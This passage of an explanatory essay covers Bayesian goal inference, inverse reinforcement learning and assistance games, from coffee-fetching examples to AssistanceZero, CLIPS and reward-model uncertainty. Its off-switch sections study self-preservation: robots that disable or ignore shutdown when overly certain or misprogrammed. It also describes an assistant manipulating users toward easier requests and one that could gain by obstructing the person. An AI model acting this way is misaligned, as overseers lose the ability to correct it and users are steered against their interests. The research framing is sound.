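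If the model of the person is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong value. Suppose the traveller's true weight on hills is 0.30, and the navigation app adds a bias of 0.80 towards the flat route. They still take the flat route on 75% of trips, so an observer who doesn't know about the app gets the same posteriors as before. The wide range after four trips includes the true weight, but the narrow range after 4,000 trips, 1.03 to 1.17, doesn't. Bayes' rule moves probability towards whichever listed hypothesis predicts the data best, and the range narrows as data accumulate even if none of the hypotheses is true.

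It can help if the observer considers several models of the person. Suppose the observer in the corridor thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. After one step to the left, the kitchen's probability is 0.86, compared with 0.98 if the observer were certain that β was 2. If the walker goes left, left, right and left, the mistake in the third step makes the lower β more likely. After all four steps, the probability that β is 0.5 is 0.88, and the kitchen's probability is 0.90. An observer who was certain that β was 2 would have reached 0.9997.

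This works only for errors the designer thought to include. Including every possible planner would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the data would fit any reward and its opposite equally well.

An observer can also check how well the best hypotheses predict the data. Suppose the walker alternates left and right for six steps. With β at 2, the posterior is evenly split between the kitchen and the exit, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. But those steps have a probability of about 0.000006 under either goal, compared with 0.016 if the walker were tossing a coin, so something is clearly wrong with the model. The same check wouldn't reveal the effect of the navigation app, because a weight of 1.10 predicts the traveller's 75% perfectly. The observer could discover that effect only by seeing which route the traveller takes without the app.

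## How can an AI assistant use an inferred goal?

Once a machine has inferred what a person wants, it can pursue the same goal for itself or help the person achieve it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that uses IRL to learn from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee. If the robot adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. A helpful robot's objective is for the person to get what they want, so it brings them the coffee.

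A person should also behave differently when an assistant is learning how to help them. IRL usually assumes that demonstrators do a task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee as fast as possible teaches a robot very little. They would teach it more by slowing down, explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the robot as two players in a cooperative game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of their shared environment, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a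 reason to learn.

In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

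Over both rounds, the staples are worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixture is worth 51. These are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. The best plan is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The same demonstration therefore means different things depending on whether the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies turn-taking games between two players, points out that how the robot updates its belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as the action the robot sees. A robot that misjudges how people teach will misread their demonstrations.

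Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, where the robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot performed better after a teaching demonstration, which visited both good areas, than after an ordinary expert demonstration, which went straight to the best area and stayed there. The researchers also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ.

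### Asking or acting

Suppose an assistant watches the walker between the café and the library. It can order their coffee or reserve them a desk. Helping correctly is worth 10, helping wrongly costs 20, and asking costs 1 and settles the matter. If p is the probability that the walker wants the café, then

value of ordering coffee = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9

After one step towards the café, the probability p is 0.88. Ordering is worth 6.4, so the assistant should ask. After two steps, p is 0.982 and ordering is worth about 9.5, so it should order. Asking and ordering are equally good when p is 0.967.

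A point estimate can't make this distinction, because it is "café" after both steps. A system that has only the point estimate has to ask both times or order both times. The same posterior can also be reused when the stakes change. If the penalty for a wrong order were 200, the assistant could ask until it was 99.5% sure.

The assistant could also wait for one more step before deciding. After the first step, there is a 79% chance that the next one will also be towards the café, which would make ordering worth about 9.5. Otherwise the odds return to even and the assistant should ask, which is worth 9. Waiting is therefore worth 9.36 on average, so it is better than asking immediately unless the delay reduces this value by more than 0.36.

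These calculations need accurate probabilities. If the assistant assumes too high a β, and so is 98% sure when the evidence justifies only 73%, it will order the coffee after one step. It will expect a value of about 9.5, but the average result will be 1.9.

### Helping to build a house

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny settings, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. With ten block types and 1,100 positions, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

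The assistant uses a neural network instead of listing the possible houses. The network takes the history of the game as input and predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The network's output serves as a posterior, but the network learns to produce it by training on simulated games rather than by applying Bayes' rule.

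A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building. With the new method, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

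The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared several models of the participants. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model predicted people's actions better.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
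| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The Boltzmann-style model was far too good at building, and the imitation model accumulated small errors. A model that combined imitation with planning was the most realistic builder, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

Real participants rated that assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones itself.

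### The off switch

Uncertainty about a person's goal can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a robot has three choices. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0, so

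benefit of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The benefit of waiting is never negative. When the assistant is 88% sure the person wants coffee, acting is worth 6.4. Waiting is worth 8.8, because the person blocks the order whenever it would be wrong. The benefit is therefore 2.4, and it falls to about 0.4 at 98% certainty and zero at 100%.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, the value of waiting falls to

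10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

At 88% confidence, waiting is still better as long as the person is wrong less than 21% of the time. At 98%, the limit is about 3.5%. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to disable the switch if the person ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

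Sometimes a machine should override the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

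The argument also changes when the AI has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy for an AI helping a perfectly rational person can then include avoiding shutdown. Letting the AI and the person exchange messages never lowers their shared reward, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often.

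Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises the more basic objection that the designers may have made a mistake in the robot's model of what people want. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. If θ is 1, the action is worth −50, but the faulty robot calculates 54. It ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that shutting down would be a mistake whatever θ is. The error and θ = 1 coincide 5% of the time, which gives an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain from the other cases.

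A prior that rules out the person's true goal causes the same failure. If an assistant is certain that the walker wants either coffee or a desk, it will treat "stop" as evidence about which of the two the walker wants, or as a mistake.

In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order restores a positive average reward of 0.9. This works only as long as the robot can't avoid situations where people can give the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the system considers its task only after meeting its safety requirements. Both approaches rely on a part of the design that doesn't depend on inferring the person's goal correctly.

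### Using instructions as evidence

People who want help usually say something. Suppose the walker takes one step towards the café and says, "Can you bring my mug?" If that request is ten times as likely from someone going to the café as from someone going elsewhere, hearing it multiplies the odds of the café by 10. The probability rises from 88% to 98.7%, so the assistant no longer needs to ask where the walker is going.

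In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this kind of inference with a two-player version of the gem maze. A human character gives a robot one instruction, and an outside observer works out which of four gems the team wants. In one example, the human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem is already within reach and the red gem is closer to a different door, so the request suggests that the team wants the yellow or the blue gem.

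The researchers showed 20 scenes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The Bayesian model's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.965 when both had the instructions and at 0.925 when neither did. The instructions also helped people identify the goal sooner.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the observer into an assistant. Their system, CLIPS, works as follows:

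1. For each possible goal, plan what both the person and the assistant should do.
2. Use Boltzmann choice to calculate how likely the person's actions are under each plan.
3. If the person gives an instruction, list short commands that would summarise part of each plan. Use a language model to estimate how likely the person's words are for each command.
4. Combine these probabilities with the prior to get a posterior over goals and plans.
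5. Take the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the posterior.

The assistant has to leave its own actions out of step 2. Otherwise, it could treat the fact that it hasn't moved yet as evidence that the person doesn't need help.

In one scene, the person asks for a red key when the maze contains several. CLIPS picks the one that fits the route the person is taking. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. When the person asks CLIPS to open a red door and there are two, CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both likely gems.

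The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal in 30 gem-maze problems and 25 household problems, such as setting a table.

| Method | Gem maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, without a planner | 0.29 | – |
| People | 0.67 | – |

Using both instructions and actions as evidence was clearly better than using either alone. In the gem maze, plans took 26% longer with instructions only and 68% longer with actions only. CLIPS's choices of assistance had a correlation of 0.96 with those of 100 people. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do without a planner.

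CLIPS considers every goal on its list, which was practical with four gems or at most 12 household tasks. It also can't ask questions. Its rule for choosing actions ignores what the assistant could learn next, so it would assign no benefit to giving up 1 to find out where the walker is going. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding planning that accounts for the value of information, as the ask-or-act calculation does.

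### Language models and uncertain rewards

Today's chatbots mostly learn from reward models, which fit scores to people's comparisons much as IRL fits rewards to actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this training discourages clarifying questions, because people usually rate one reply at a time. A confident guess may get a higher rating than a question whose benefit appears only in the next reply.

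Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking about an unclear task. It would also gain less from fooling the user, since the judge would know what the task was. They have not tested this proposal.

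A smaller change is to add uncertainty to the reward model. Most reward models return a single score, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of adding a range to it. Two train several versions of part of the model and measure how much their scores differ. A third switches off random parts of one model and measures how much its score varies. The fourth calculates an approximate Bayesian posterior for the model's final layer.

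Suppose reply A scores 2.0 ± 0.5 and reply B scores 1.0 ± 0.3. The point estimates give a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and the ends of the ranges give chances from 55% to 86%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the model gives high confidence that A is better. If both ranges were ± 0.8, they would overlap, and it might be worth asking more people to compare the replies.

The researchers trained the models on three sets of comparisons, each containing about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but on one dataset it did worse than a group of small networks. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained to score replies, a starting point that most earlier studies hadn't used. Larger models brought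 diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

*RewardUQ* measures only the quality of the scores and ranges, not whether a chatbot trained with them behaves better. The ranges also describe uncertainty about how the people who supplied the comparisons would judge a reply, so an assistant can't use them to work out whether a user who types "book the usual" means a table or a train.

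Developers can also write values down. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why, and the company uses this text in training. People can read and criticise these values directly, and no algorithm has to infer them from behaviour. The model still has to infer each user's goal.

### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying a person's preferences, the aim assumed so far, is the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. The paper argues that preferences come from deeper values and reasons, depend on the situation and on other people, and change over time. It adds that people may be unable to rank some options, such as two very different careers.

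A change in the user's goal is a particular problem because the assistant can cause it. Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 10 for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and maximises its total reward over many requests. It can gain 6 by persuading the user to ask for something easier. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that people form some of their preferences while they interact with a system. If satisfied preferences are the only measure of success, a system that respects people can look the same as one that changes what they want.

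Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training with human ratings already partly works this way, because raters judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless. Their answers are therefore evidence about a standard more than about their own wishes.

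One reply is to define preferences more broadly. Bowling and colleagues define preferences over entire histories, so a person's preferences could include not being manipulated. An assistant could also aim for what a person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this works when people change their minds because they learned something, but think it fails when the values themselves change, because neither the old nor the new preferences are then better informed.

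Another reply is that an assistant can't tell what a particular user wants from its role alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it still has to learn each user's preferences. They also accept reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against cost. The dispute is therefore mainly about assistants that help someone with many parts of life over a long period.

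Under this view, Bayesian goal inference could still help work out what a user is trying to do, and the role would determine whether and how to help. Its hypotheses could also include rules the person might be following, such as never opening a colleague's post. IRL could learn trade-offs within a limited task, or a standard from people's judgements about good assistance.

Bayesian IRL could add a measure of uncertainty, but it would need a different model to represent options that a person can't rank. Suppose someone chooses each of two careers half the time. A reward function treats them as equally good, so with β = 1, if either career improves by 1, the person should choose it 73% of the time. If they still choose it half the time, they may have no ranking to infer, and narrowing the posterior wouldn't change that.

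None of these methods can determine from behaviour alone whether a norm is good. If most drivers on a road break the speed limit, IRL will infer that they value speed, and a rule inferred from their driving will permit speeding. Someone has to decide that the car shouldn't follow the drivers' example.

### When people disagree

An assistant that serves several people also needs a way to combine their goals. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that researchers often use to justify adding them up. It assumes that each person and the AI system follow the axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

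U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and behaviour can't determine them. Because β and the strength of a preference can't be separated, a traveller whose inferred weight on hills is twice another's may dislike hills twice as much or may choose more consistently. Comparing the two travellers' feelings requires an assumption that their records can't test.

Standard reward models combine people's preferences differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training one on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an option gets a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank three replies in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Reply A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins although most people rank A first. With only two replies, the majority's choice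 wins even if the majority barely cares and the minority would suffer serious harm.

People may also mislead a system that combines their goals. Suppose an office thermostat averages two workers' preferred temperatures. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so it should be set to 22. If the second worker claims to want 28, it is set to 24, the temperature that worker actually wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies whether learning from people's actions can reduce this incentive to exaggerate. In the paper's game, people first choose options for themselves, and the robot then tries to maximise everyone's total reward. To exaggerate, a person has to choose options they like less, just as the second worker would have to sit in a room at 28 degrees to make the claim convincing.

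Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected by each system agree on standards for it than have one system maximise everybody's combined preferences. Such agreements may also be hard to reach, but people can accept the same rule for different reasons. The two workers might agree that nobody changes the thermostat without asking, and an assistant could follow that rule without calculating whose discomfort matters more.
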